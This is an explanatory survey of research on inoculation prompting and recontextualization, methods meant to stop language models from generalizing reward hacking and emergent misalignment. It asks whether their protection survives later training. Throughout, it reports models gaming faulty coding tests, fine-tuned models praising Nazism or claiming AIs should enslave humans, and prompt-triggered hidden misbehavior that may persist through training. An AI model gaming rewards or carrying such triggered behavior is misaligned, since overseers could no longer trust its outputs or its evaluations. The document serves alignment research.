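# Whether inoculation prompting and recontextualization still protect a model after later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

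## What are inoculation prompting and recontextualization, and what would it mean for their effect to last?

Inoculation prompting and recontextualization are two methods of training large language models when the training examples or scores sometimes reward bad behavior along with good. Developers leave the flawed examples or scores alone and change the prompts that go with them, so that the model does not carry the bad behavior into ordinary use. Researchers published both methods in October 2025. The methods belong to a wider approach called generalization control, in which developers change how they present training to a model to keep a behavior it learns there from spreading.

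Most experiments on the two methods test a model right after it is trained with one of them. Commercial models usually go through more rounds of training after that, and far fewer experiments check whether the protection lasts through those rounds.

### How developers post-train a model

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Pretraining gives the model its fluency and its knowledge of the world, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* explains. All later training is called post-training, and most of it is of two kinds.

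In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with answers and adjust the model's weights to make it more likely to give those answers to those prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers itself, a scoring procedure rates each one, and training shifts the weights toward the answers that scored well. The score may come from a second model that imitates human preferences, or from an automatic check such as running a program against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning is normally on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has just produced, whereas off-policy training uses answers from elsewhere.

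Developers chain these stages together, often more than once. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recounts how DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was first fine-tuned on a small amount of worked reasoning and then trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. It was then fine-tuned again on the best outputs of the model so far, followed by more reinforcement learning. A bad habit from the first round of reinforcement learning can therefore reappear in the data for the next stage unless someone filters it out. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes fine-tuning followed by three reinforcement learning stages, and the open recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight stages in all, with separate ones for reasoning, coding, instruction following and several kinds of tool use. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, point out that people often continue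 to fine-tune models after release, especially those with downloadable weights, and that unwanted behavior can emerge or return at any stage.

### Reward hacking and emergent misalignment

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) built a simple environment of coding problems whose tests are wrong, so an honest solution fails. A model can still earn the reward by ending the program before any test runs, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs.

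Emergent misalignment, broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behavior, is a larger worry than cheating on coding tests. The standard example comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole and didn't mention it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on held-back tasks. It also changed in ways unrelated to code: it asserted that AIs should enslave humans, gave illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology. Across a set of selected questions, it gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, against zero for the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50 percent.

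Reward hacking can have the same effect. Jose and Stastny found that misconduct rose as their models learned to hack, replicating a 2025 result from MacDiarmid and colleagues. Jose and Stastny's tests included scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Misconduct did not rise in training runs where the model never learned to hack.

In a control experiment that points toward a remedy, Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching purposes. These models did not become broadly misaligned. Because only the requests differed, the team suspected that broad misalignment depends on the intent the training data seem to reveal.

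### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a procedure based on that observation. A developer works out which unwanted behavior the data would teach, writes a short instruction that requests or permits it, and adds the instruction to the training prompts. The developer leaves the answers unchanged, fine-tunes the model as usual, and removes the instruction at deployment. Ordinary fine-tuning uses pairs (x, y) of a prompt and an answer, while inoculation prompting uses (x′, y), where x′ is the prompt with the instruction added.

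Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a harmless toy example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They took school-level math problems, rewrote every answer in Spanish and in capital letters without changing the mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the result. The model learned both habits and showed them on general chat prompts too. They then trained on the same data with the line "You always speak in Spanish" in front of each example. When tested without that line, the model almost always answered in English, though often still in capitals. When the training line asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitalization. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its learning of capitals, but this did not happen with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

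Developers can also treat only part of a dataset. When half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, an untreated model answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time. A model trained with the Spanish instruction on only the Spanish half reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues then applied the method to emergent misalignment. They put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the insecure-code examples, and did the same with a dataset of reward hacks and one of unpopular tastes in art and music. Misaligned answers became much rarer in all three cases. A prompt that closely resembled a working one but didn't mention the flaw in the code gave no protection. The treated models also still wrote insecure code without the prompt. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because their instruction described malice in general rather than faulty code. An inoculated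 model may therefore be protected against one effect of its training data and have no protection against another, so any claim that protection lasts has to specify which behavior it covers.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same idea and adopted the name at Daniel Tan's suggestion. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they tried to keep the model from learning the reward hack itself. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, on basic Python problems that each came with one visible test. Every training answer was a hack, a function that returned the exact value the test expected. The inoculation prompt told the model that its code should "only work on the provided test case" and fail on everything else. After training, the team counted a solution as correct if it passed the visible test and two hidden ones, and as a hack if it passed only the visible one.

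The inoculated models hacked less and solved more problems than models trained on the same data with plain prompts. Two of the four inoculation prompts left the model better at the task than it had been before training, although the data contained no honest solutions. Wichers and colleagues think this is probably because hacks still demonstrate correct Python syntax and how to follow instructions. They also tried irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on C#, which worked much less well, so a difference between training and test prompts cannot by itself explain the effect.

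The team found similar benefits in three other settings: a spurious pattern in restaurant reviews, toxic replies on Reddit, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users who are wrong. In the sycophancy setting, the method was sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well as an inoculation prompt, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it far less effective. As a rough guide, Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the prompt that most strongly elicits the unwanted behavior before training. The correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the behavior and how well it inoculated ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across settings. The usual explanation is that a model that already misbehaves on request has little left to learn from examples of misbehavior.

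### Recontextualization

Both teams worked with fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, and a prompt that invites hacking tends to produce more of it. Jose and Stastny note, as one drawback of inoculation prompting, that it can speed up the reward hacking whose consequences it is meant to contain.

Recontextualization avoids this by using two prompts. The model generates answers under a prompt that discourages the misbehavior, then trains on them as if they answered a prompt that permits it. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues introduced the method in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025).

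For example, in a coding task with a faulty test, the developer first asks for a general solution and tells the model not to tailor the code to the tests. The model writes several solutions, and the usual scoring procedure rates them, including the faulty test. Before updating the weights, the developer replaces the instruction with one that allows tailoring. The model then trains on the permissive prompt paired with answers it wrote under the strict one. Neither instruction is present at deployment.

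| Method | Prompt that generates the answer | Prompt the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Neutral | Neutral |
| Inoculation prompting in fine-tuning | None (the answers already exist) | Requests or permits the misbehavior |
| Inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning | Requests or permits the misbehavior | The same prompt |
| Recontextualization | Discourages the misbehavior | Permits the misbehavior |

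After the swap, an honest answer is paired with a prompt that allows cheating, so the model practices behaving well when it has permission not to. An answer that cheats despite the strict instruction now looks like compliance with a request. Azarbal and colleagues report less misbehavior in four settings, including sycophancy and code that special-cases incorrect tests. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers under one prompt and trains on them under another, so the training is only partly on-policy. This is a drawback because many reinforcement learning algorithms assume fully on-policy training.

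### What the test prompt can hide

The measured effect of either method depends on the prompt used in the test. A clean evaluation leaves out the training-time prompt, as most users would, and a wrapped evaluation restores it. The two can give opposite results. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models whose training data taught them to identify as Adolf Hitler. The inoculation prompt asked them to answer personal questions as a well-known person of the 20th century might. Without a system prompt, none of the inoculated models identified as Hitler. When the inoculation prompt was restored, they did so in 90 percent of answers, and slight paraphrases of the prompt also produced high rates.

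Misalignment that appears only when a prompt shares features with the training context is called conditional misalignment. Even a prompt that doesn't invite misbehavior can trigger it. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring out emergent misalignment in models they had inoculated on insecure code. The effect varies by model. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation increased compliance with requests for the unwanted behavior in two of the six models they tested.

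These results show that an inoculated model can retain a behavior it no longer displays. Later training might therefore bring the behavior back without teaching the model anything new, just by weakening the link between the behavior and its trigger. This is an inference from single-stage experiments and needs to be tested directly.

### Four senses of lasting

The protected stage is the training stage in which a developer applies inoculation prompting or recontextualization. A later stage is any training after it without the protective prompts. Researchers who ask whether protection lasts may mean any of four situations, and a good result in one does not guarantee a good result in another.

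(a) **More steps of the protected stage.** The developer trains for longer with the same protective prompt. Nothing else changes, but the model's response to the prompt may drift over the extra steps. Wichers and colleagues saw preliminary signs that the prompt's effect weakened this way in two of their settings.

(b) **Later training on harmless data.** The model is then trained on mathematics, reasoning or some specialist subject, with data that neither shows nor rewards the old misbehavior. Any loss of protection would be a side effect of changing the weights for another purpose. He and colleagues test this by training on 6,000 reasoning examples after suppressing a behavior.

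(c) **Re-exposure** happens when a later stage again teaches or rewards the original misbehavior, this time without protection. For example, a second round of reinforcement learning might include a coding environment with the same loophole, and nobody adds the prompt. Some relapse is likely because the training now teaches the behavior directly, so the informative comparison is with a model that went through the same later stage but never had the protection.

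He and colleagues give a reason to test harmless training and re-exposure separately, although they studied a different suppression method, ordinary fine-tuning on safety data. They started with a model that insecure code had made broadly misaligned, and the safety data lowered its rate of misaligned answers to 3.83 percent. Training on another 18,000 examples of insecure code raised the rate to 14.82 percent. Training on harmless reasoning data instead barely changed it, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought the repair had held.

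(d) **Resistance to new misbehavior in later reinforcement learning.** In this case, the protection is applied before the model has learned to hack. The model then learns to hack during reinforcement learning with a flawed score and ordinary prompts, and the question is whether this makes it broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny study this case with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated articles that assert a claim so that it acts as if the claim were true. Their roughly 56,000 documents presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, on the grounds that it helps developers find and fix loopholes.

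The medical metaphor fits this last sense best, since a vaccine comes before the infection. Inoculation prompting as its inventors tested it is closer to a precaution during exposure, because the protective prompt is present while the model trains on the bad examples. Both Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and evaluated each model directly after that one stage. Azarbal and colleagues extended the idea to training on the model's own scored answers, and they also evaluated the model at the end of the protected stage.

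Tan and colleagues ran one two-stage experiment, but the extra stage came before the inoculated fine-tuning. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Alice answers in capitals and one called Bob answers in Spanish. They then fine-tuned it on capitalized Spanish answers, with "You are Bob." as the inoculation prompt. This prompt kept the model from learning to answer in Spanish about as well as a prompt that mentioned Spanish directly, while "You are Alice." was less effective against capitals. Earlier training can therefore make a prompt work as an inoculation. The experiment had no third stage to test how long the protection would last.

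## What does an inoculated model learn, and what does that predict about later training?

An inoculated model that passes a clean evaluation may have learned little of the bad behavior, or it may have fully learned the behavior but show it only when something in the prompt triggers it. Later training could affect these two kinds of model very differently.

Researchers have proposed three explanations of what inoculation does, here called less pressure, changed meaning and conditionalization. The evidence suggests that more than one is correct, and that their relative importance varies with the model, the data and the prompt.

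### Three accounts of inoculation

Tan and colleagues favor the explanation that the inoculation prompt reduces the pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general. Fine-tuning changes a model most where it predicts the training answers badly. For each token (a word or part of a word), the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.02 under an ordinary prompt and 0.5 under a prompt instructing it to be harmful. The second prompt lowers the loss from 3.9 to 0.7. The push that training gives to that token's score equals 1 − p, so it falls from 0.98 to 0.5.

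Two of their experiments fit this. In one, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on capitalized Spanish answers with a prompt that asked for Spanish. As training went on, capitalized English answers quickly became almost certain under a neutral prompt, while the probability of Spanish answers soon leveled off. In the other, the training data contained 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger string in the user's message and 6,000 of secure code without it. Telling the model that it was malicious gave little protection against the trigger. Telling it that it was malicious only when an unusual token appeared, which is the only one of the two prompts that predicts which answers will be bad, worked well even though the prompt did not name the token.

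On the changed-meaning account, a prompt changes what a behavior implies about the model. Pretraining text links cheating with other bad traits, so training on unexplained cheating may push a model toward those traits too. A prompt that permits the cheating would break the link. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic proposed this explanation for reward hacking, according to *Conditional misalignment* by Jan Dubiński and colleagues. The control experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which users asked for the insecure code, seemed to support the idea. Tan and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why a prompt about malice worked on their dataset of unpopular tastes, which contains nothing harmful. They suggest that the model perceives malign intent in the data and that the prompt accounts for that intent.

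If inoculation works mainly by changing what a hack means, an honest statement that the hack is acceptable should protect well even if it elicits little misbehavior. If it works mainly by reducing the pressure on the model to change, the best prompt is the one that makes the bad answers most likely. In an online discussion of the paper by Wichers and colleagues, a project member described moving from the first view toward the second. The original theory was that instructions matching the rewarded behavior would keep the model obedient while it hacked. The project member now thinks the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training does not strengthen a reward-hacking persona.

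*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) offers the third account, conditionalization. A behavior is conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the model shows the behavior much more strongly with the pattern than under varied prompts without it. Any fixed pattern can have this effect, even a sentence unrelated to the behavior. The model learns the behavior in full, but mainly as a response to the pattern. Wanted behavior can be conditionalized in the same way.

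These accounts overlap. Riché and Warncke suggest that a good inoculation prompt quickly links the prompt to the unwanted behavior alone, and that once this link is strong, the model no longer needs to learn a general version of the behavior. Tan and colleagues also allow that inoculated models may learn to show the behavior only when a trigger is present.

### A formula for how much carries over

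Wichers and colleagues sketch a simple model of inoculation in an appendix to their paper. They write T(M, C) for how strongly a model M shows some trait in a context C. M₀ is the model before training, C₀ is the neutral context, and Cₛ is the context with an inoculation prompt s. Mₛ is the model after training with that prompt. The ratio k compares how much training changed the trait in the two contexts:

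k = [T(Mₛ, C₀) − T(M₀, C₀)] / [T(Mₛ, Cₛ) − T(M₀, Cₛ)]

If k is 1, training changed the trait by the same amount with and without the prompt. If k is 0, the whole change stayed behind the prompt. Wichers and colleagues also assume that training continues until the trait, with the prompt present, reaches the level T* that the data or scores favor. The level in the neutral context is then:

T(Mₛ, C₀) = T(M₀, C₀) + k × [T* − T(M₀, Cₛ)]

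The term in square brackets is the gap between what the training data favor and what the prompt already elicits. If the prompt elicits a lot of bad behavior, the gap is small and the model has little to learn. This expresses the less-pressure account mathematically, and the team bases its rule for choosing prompts on it.

The table applies the formula to invented numbers. The trait is the reward-hacking rate, which is 10 percent in the neutral context before training. The training data favor a rate of 90 percent.

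| Prompt used in training | Rate it elicits before training | k | Change with the prompt present | Rate without the prompt after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | +80 | 90 |
| Mild request to hack | 30 | 0.8 | +60 | 58 |
| Strong request to hack | 80 | 0.8 | +10 | 18 |
| Extreme request to hack | 100 | 0.8 | −10 | 2 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 10 | 0.1 | +80 | 18 |

The model trained with the strong request and the one trained with the irrelevant sentence both score 18 percent on the clean evaluation, and both hack 90 percent of the time when their training prompt is restored. But training with the strong request raised hacking under that prompt by only 10 points, because the untrained model already hacked on request. Training with the irrelevant sentence raised it by 80 points, and nearly all of the change appears only when the prompt is present. Telling these cases apart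 requires also testing the untrained model under the same prompt, because the trained models' clean and wrapped scores are the same.

A small k also limits how much of a useful skill the model gains in ordinary use. Suppose training should raise the skill's score from 20 to 80, and the prompt has no effect on that skill before training. The model then reaches 68 in ordinary use if k is 0.8, but only 26 if k is 0.1.

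Wichers and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-4.1 mini. They trained it on half of a set of 3,372 user instructions, with answers that showed two traits, such as playfulness and brevity. The inoculation prompt asked for just one of the traits. Inoculating against brevity worked very well and left almost all of the playfulness. When the traits were empathy and playfulness, inoculating against playfulness also blocked empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. The team measured eight traits under two sets of training answers, with two prompts for each set. The resulting 32 estimates of k were consistently close to 1, and somewhat lower where the effects were large.

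This result does not carry over to every model. Riché and Warncke recreated the setting with Qwen2.5 and about 10,000 examples, and a fixed inoculation prompt suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one, which suggests a much smaller k in the formula. The larger dataset may be part of the reason, since they also found that irrelevant prompts suppressed traits more as the dataset grew. The formula was meant only as a rough guide, and it describes the end of the protected stage, with no term for later training.

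### How much does the wording matter?

If conditionalization fully explained inoculation, an irrelevant sentence would protect as well as a request for the bad behavior. Riché and Warncke tested this in seven settings taken from the two original inoculation papers. Their irrelevant prompts included "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise" and the persona of a New York perfume designer.

The irrelevant prompts strongly suppressed some traits in the two-trait setting. They had a moderate effect in the settings with bad medical advice, insecure code, reward hacking and toxic Reddit replies. In the Spanish-and-capitals setting, they made the traits generalize better rather than suppressing them, and results in a coding setting were inconclusive. Training with one ordinary system prompt and testing with another was enough to reduce emergent misalignment from insecure code. Most of these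 results come from a single training run per condition. Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalization inflates some measurements of inoculation, but that when an inoculation prompt works well, its effect on the targeted trait is mostly real.

They also point out that some inoculation prompts describe everything the data teach. For example, if the prompt tells the model to give harmful medical advice and the dataset contains harmful medical advice, the model has almost nothing left to learn. The bad trait then stays low because the prompt has stopped learning in general, so the result provides little evidence about whether inoculation can block bad lessons while letting the model learn good ones.

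In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found a much larger role for the prompt's meaning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers written in an "evil" persona and scored how strongly the trained model expressed it, from 0 to 100. Random sentences and neutral instructions left 97 and 95 percent of the evil expression, respectively. Prompts that asked for sycophancy left 66 percent on average, though results varied widely between prompts. Rotating among three prompts that asked for evil cut the score from 91.7 to 31.6.

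The same team measured how well the model predicted the evil answers before training on them. The average loss per token was 3.703 with no added prompt, 3.358 with the evil prompts and 3.831 with neutral ones. The evil prompts therefore made each token about 40 percent more probable (geometric mean) than no added prompt did. This directly supports the explanation that evil prompts reduce the pressure on the model to change during training.

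Grant and colleagues still found some conditionalization. When they evaluated a model under a different system prompt from the one used in training, most of the evil expression that had remained after inoculation disappeared. Several models trained with irrelevant prompts became less evil too. This helps reconcile their findings with those of Riché and Warncke, because irrelevant prompts look more protective when the test also differs from training in other ways.

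Paraphrasing the prompt is another way to separate the accounts. The changed-meaning account predicts that thousands of rewordings with the same meaning should protect about as well as one fixed sentence. The less-pressure account predicts the same, as long as each rewording elicits the behavior equally well. In practice, varying the wording weakens the protection. In Riché and Warncke's insecure-code setting, rewording the prompt eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment. Grant and colleagues trained on sycophantic answers and measured a sycophancy score of 94.1 without protection, 41.1 with three rotating prompts and 5.6 on average with a single fixed prompt. Part of a fixed prompt's benefit therefore seems to come from repeating the same wording. Riché and Warncke caution that rewording may also slow down genuine inoculation, so conditionalization may not explain all of the lost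 protection.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports tests on three 6.9-billion-parameter models. A strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.2–0.3 percent and did better than placebo prompts. Some of this protection remained even when the prompt was present during testing. If the models had fully learned the misalignment and only tied it to the prompt, restoring the prompt should have brought all of it back.

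An experiment without any protective prompt also supports the less-pressure explanation. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of add-on weights, called an adapter, to produce only the unwanted trait. They froze this adapter and attached it to the model while they trained a second adapter on the mixed data, then removed the frozen one. The frozen adapter gave the model no information about its situation, but it still suppressed the unwanted trait and lowered the initial loss on the training data.

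Inoculation prompts largely failed in three settings where the model, before training, could not or would not show the trait on request, but adapters worked. One setting taught a letter-shifting cipher the model did not know, and another taught hate speech it refused to write. Where inoculation succeeded, something other than the trainable weights already supplied the behavior. The adapter results show that inoculation does not require an explanation in words, at least in supervised fine-tuning. Conditionalization remains possible, because removing an adapter also changes the conditions between training and use.

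### Which prompts bring the behavior back?

Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts other than the inoculation prompt can also trigger misalignment in an inoculated model. If only the exact prompt did so, conditionalization would matter little in practice, since few users would type it by chance. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in eight training runs, then tested the resulting models under other system prompts. Harmless instructions, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" or a request to be direct and honest, brought out misaligned answers. A prompt that encouraged politically incorrect answers had an especially strong effect. None of these prompts made the original GPT-4.1 or a version trained on secure code misaligned, so the inoculated training must have created the response.

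An instruction with the opposite meaning to the inoculation prompt can also trigger the trained behavior. The team returned to data that taught a model to identify as Adolf Hitler, this time with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." They excluded one of ten training runs because inoculation failed. In the other nine, the model almost never called itself Hitler without a system prompt, compared with 31 percent without inoculation. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100 percent. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced substantial rates. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models and brought others to 90 percent. Broad misalignment followed the same pattern more weakly, at 6 percent without a system prompt and 13 percent with one, compared with 11 percent in models without inoculation.

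Inoculated models showed the Hitler persona nearly every time they were given the prompt, while untreated models showed it in under a third of answers. This difference is hard to explain by less pressure alone. The training seems to have concentrated the behavior in responses to the prompt. The results also varied with the inoculation prompt. When the prompt was about a well-known person of the 20th century, only close variants of it triggered the persona.

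Dubiński and colleagues then revisited the control experiment in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. After this training, GPT-4.1 showed almost no broad misalignment on standard questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the questions had an educational frame like the one used in training. GPT-4o stayed below half a percent. For GPT-4.1, then, a harmless reason for the bad code restricted when the model showed broad misalignment but did not stop the model from learning it.

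All of these experiments were off-policy. To compare them with on-policy training, the team asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, and fine-tuned each model on both sets of answers. They discarded any answer containing a word that began with "a", so that a model trained on its own answers would still have something to learn. With the inoculation prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6 percent after training on Qwen's. The GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under a harmless variant of the prompt or one with the opposite meaning. On-policy training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

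Conditional misalignment also rose as the training answers became less probable under the model. This fits the explanation that training on a model's own answers puts less pressure on it to change. Those answers are already more probable, so the model learns less behavior that depends on the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw a related pattern in their reinforcement learning runs, where inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. Adding a permissive prompt to finished episodes and fine-tuning on them did not prevent the misalignment. The permission had much the same meaning in both cases, so meaning alone does not explain the difference.

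Reasoning in the training data may also help. After training on answers written without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4 percent of the time under the restored prompt. When Dubiński and colleagues instead used answers that Qwen3-32B had written after reasoning, the rate was 3.1 percent with the reasoning included in the training data and 6.3 percent with it removed. They suggest that reasoning such as "the user wants an incorrect answer" acts as an extended inoculation. But most of the drop occurred even with the reasoning removed, so the format or the answers themselves must account for much of it.

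The similarity of a prompt's wording to the inoculation prompt does not fully predict whether it will bring the behavior back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that prompts were more likely to do so when they produced activations (the numerical values inside the network) similar to those the inoculation prompt produces. This could explain how a sentence with the opposite meaning works as a trigger, since a ban on unexpected characters may still produce many of the same activations as a request for them.

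Prompts that protect well may also be strong triggers. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment by Joseph Bejjani in which a small Llama model learned to give risky financial advice. The prompts that best prevented emergent misalignment in ordinary use also best restored it, with a nearly perfect correlation. Adapters appear to leave fewer accidental triggers. Riché and colleagues found that the basic adapter method produced fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting did, although a more elaborate version that kept more of the wanted trait produced several.

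### A look inside an inoculated model

An activation study from August 2026 tested the less-pressure and conditionalization explanations on Qwen2.5-14B. It fine-tuned four copies of the model on the same bad medical advice, changing only the system prompt. The first copy had no protective prompt, the second had "You are a malicious, evil assistant," the third had neutral facts such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all," and the fourth had 2,500 paraphrases of the evil prompt. A fifth copy was trained on correct medical advice.

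On 41 questions unrelated to medicine, asked without any training prompt, the unprotected model gave misaligned answers 37.4 percent of the time. The rate was 3.6 percent after training with the fixed evil prompt, 14.3 percent with neutral facts and 16.7 percent with paraphrases. The original model's rate was 3.7 percent, so by this test the fixed evil prompt prevented all of the damage.

The results were different for the medical advice itself. A judge scored answers to held-back medical questions from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched the bad advice in the data. The unprotected model scored 0.765. The model trained with the evil prompt scored 0.048 without the prompt, about the same as the original model, but 0.787 with it. It could match the bad advice as closely as the unprotected model, but did so only with the prompt. Tan and colleagues, however, found that their inoculated models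 still wrote insecure code without the prompt. Whether the narrow behavior appears without the prompt therefore depends on the setting.

The author also measured the models' activations along a single direction, the difference between the average activations of the unprotected misaligned model and those of the original. Removing this direction from a misaligned model reduced its misaligned answers from 24.9 to 3.9 percent, while removing a random direction of the same size only reduced them to 21.1 percent. On this measure, all the protected models looked at least as far from misaligned as the model trained on correct advice when tested without their training prompts. With the prompts restored, they moved about halfway toward the unprotected model, to a similar degree for the evil prompt, its paraphrases and the neutral facts. After accounting for how well each prompt suppressed misaligned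 answers, the author found no sign that a meaningful prompt left less of this direction in the model's activations.

On a smaller set of eight questions, restoring the evil prompt raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 36.8 percent. The untrained model reached 39.7 percent under the same prompt, so the prompt alone can explain the increase, without any hidden misalignment. Restoring the neutral facts raised the rate to 22.6 percent in the model trained with them, compared with 0.2 percent in the untrained model, so the prompt alone does not explain that increase. Four short factual sentences that the trained model had never seen produced rates between 17 and 24 percent. An instruction to write in complete sentences left the rate at 0.3 percent, so the trigger may be any plain statement of fact in the system prompt.

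The model trained with the evil prompt clearly learned to give bad medical advice and tied that behavior to the prompt. Its behavior gives no evidence of extra broad misalignment learned in training, as expected if a model is under less pressure to learn a trait that the prompt already elicits. Its activations leave some doubt, because restoring the prompt shifted them more than it shifted an untrained model's. The prompt could also hide a small amount of learned misalignment, since it already makes any model misbehave.

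Grant and colleagues similarly found that a smaller model still changed despite inoculation, though less than an unprotected one. Training on evil answers moved the unprotected model's activations 5.7 units along a direction associated with evil, and the inoculated model's 2.2 units. Each study relies mainly on one model and one kind of bad data.

### What the accounts predict about later training

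The predictions below are inferences from these experiments, all of which tested models without a later stage.

Re-exposure, meaning a later stage that rewards the bad behavior without the protective prompt, should most clearly distinguish the less-pressure explanation from conditionalization. If the model learned little, the later stage has to teach the behavior almost from the beginning, and the model should learn it about as fast as one that never saw the bad data. If the model learned the behavior but tied it to a prompt, the later stage only has to extend it to ordinary prompts, so it should return quickly. For example, of the two invented models with clean scores of 18 percent, the one trained with an irrelevant sentence has already gained 80 points in the prompted context, and later training could draw on all of that gain.

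A quick return of the misbehavior would not prove that the model had stored it. The protected stage also teaches the subject matter and the answer format, which could speed up later learning of anything similar. A fair comparison needs a model trained on good answers to the same questions, such as the copy of Qwen2.5-14B trained on correct medical advice. That copy's activations had moved 61 percent of the way toward the misaligned model's, even though its answers were as well behaved as the original model's. Much of what looks like stored misalignment may therefore be ordinary learning about medicine.

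If the protected stage changes what a hack means to the model, that meaning should determine whether broad misalignment returns along with hacking. Suppose the model learned during that stage that a certain hack is acceptable, and later encounters the same hack without the prompt. If it still treats the hack as acceptable, it should start hacking again without becoming broadly misaligned. If it learned that the hack was acceptable only with the prompt, hacking without it should lead to broad misalignment. A relearning test would need to measure both hacking and broad misalignment to distinguish these cases.

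If the less-pressure explanation is right, harmless later training should have little effect, because there is little behavior to bring back. If conditionalization is right, several outcomes are possible. Later training might weaken the link between the behavior and the prompt, so that the behavior spreads to ordinary use, or it might leave the link intact, so that the model still does well on clean tests while the trigger keeps working. The second outcome has a precedent. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave models hidden triggers and found that, under some conditions, the triggered behavior survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. To find out which outcome has occurred, a developer needs to run wrapped evaluations both before and after the later stage.

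The prompts used in later training might also matter. If a prompt can act as a trigger by producing activations similar to those from the inoculation prompt, later training could bring out the behavior learned during inoculation, even with prompts whose text looks unrelated. In reinforcement learning, the model would then produce that behavior in its own outputs, and a flawed reward function could reinforce it. A model inoculated with neutral facts would be especially exposed, since system prompts often contain plain statements about the date, the user or the product.

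Another suppression method provides some evidence that suppressed behavior may remain stored in a model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a defense that edits a model's weights to suppress broad misalignment. A trigger prompt like those used for inoculation raised the defended model's misalignment measure past the threshold that the researchers use to define the onset of misalignment. They tested only one strength of the trigger, and the model had not been inoculated.

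For recontextualization, the formula suggests a better outcome, at least early in training. Answers written under the strict prompt contain less misbehavior than the permissive prompt would normally elicit. The gap in the formula is therefore negative, as it is for the extreme request in the table, and training reduces the unwanted trait even when the prompt permits it. The model should then misbehave less when given its training prompt and relearn the misbehavior more slowly. But the formula assumes a fixed target, and in reinforcement learning the answers change as the model does. If hacks become common despite the strict prompt and keep earning reward, the gap closes and the advantage disappears.

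Later training may also bring back some behaviors faster than others in the same model. If the evil-prompt version of Qwen2.5-14B were fine-tuned on bad medical advice again, this time without the prompt, the bad advice should return quickly, because the model can already give it. Broad misalignment should take longer to appear if the model learned little of it the first time.

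## Does the protection weaken as the same training run goes on?

The simplest test of durability is to keep the protective prompt in place and train for longer. The data and the reward stay the same, so any loss of protection must come from the extra optimization. One team saw hints of such a loss in supervised fine-tuning but gave no figures. Reinforcement learning tests have given conflicting results on how well inoculation works to begin with, and several evaluate the model soon after it has mastered the hack.

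### More steps of supervised fine-tuning

In preliminary runs in their coding and Reddit settings, Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation prevented the bad behavior less well when training went on for more steps. They give no hacking rates or toxicity scores for these longer runs, so the loss of protection could be slight or nearly total. Their main coding runs lasted only about 50 to 200 steps, and the Reddit model made a single pass through 24,000 examples. Their shorter summary of the work describes the extra training as more epochs (more passes through the same data), so training longer on fresh examples might have a different effect.

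They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's initial understanding of the prompt. The inoculation prompt is in every training example, so the data include no examples of how the model should answer without it. A model that hacks only when asked and a model that always hacks fit this data equally well.

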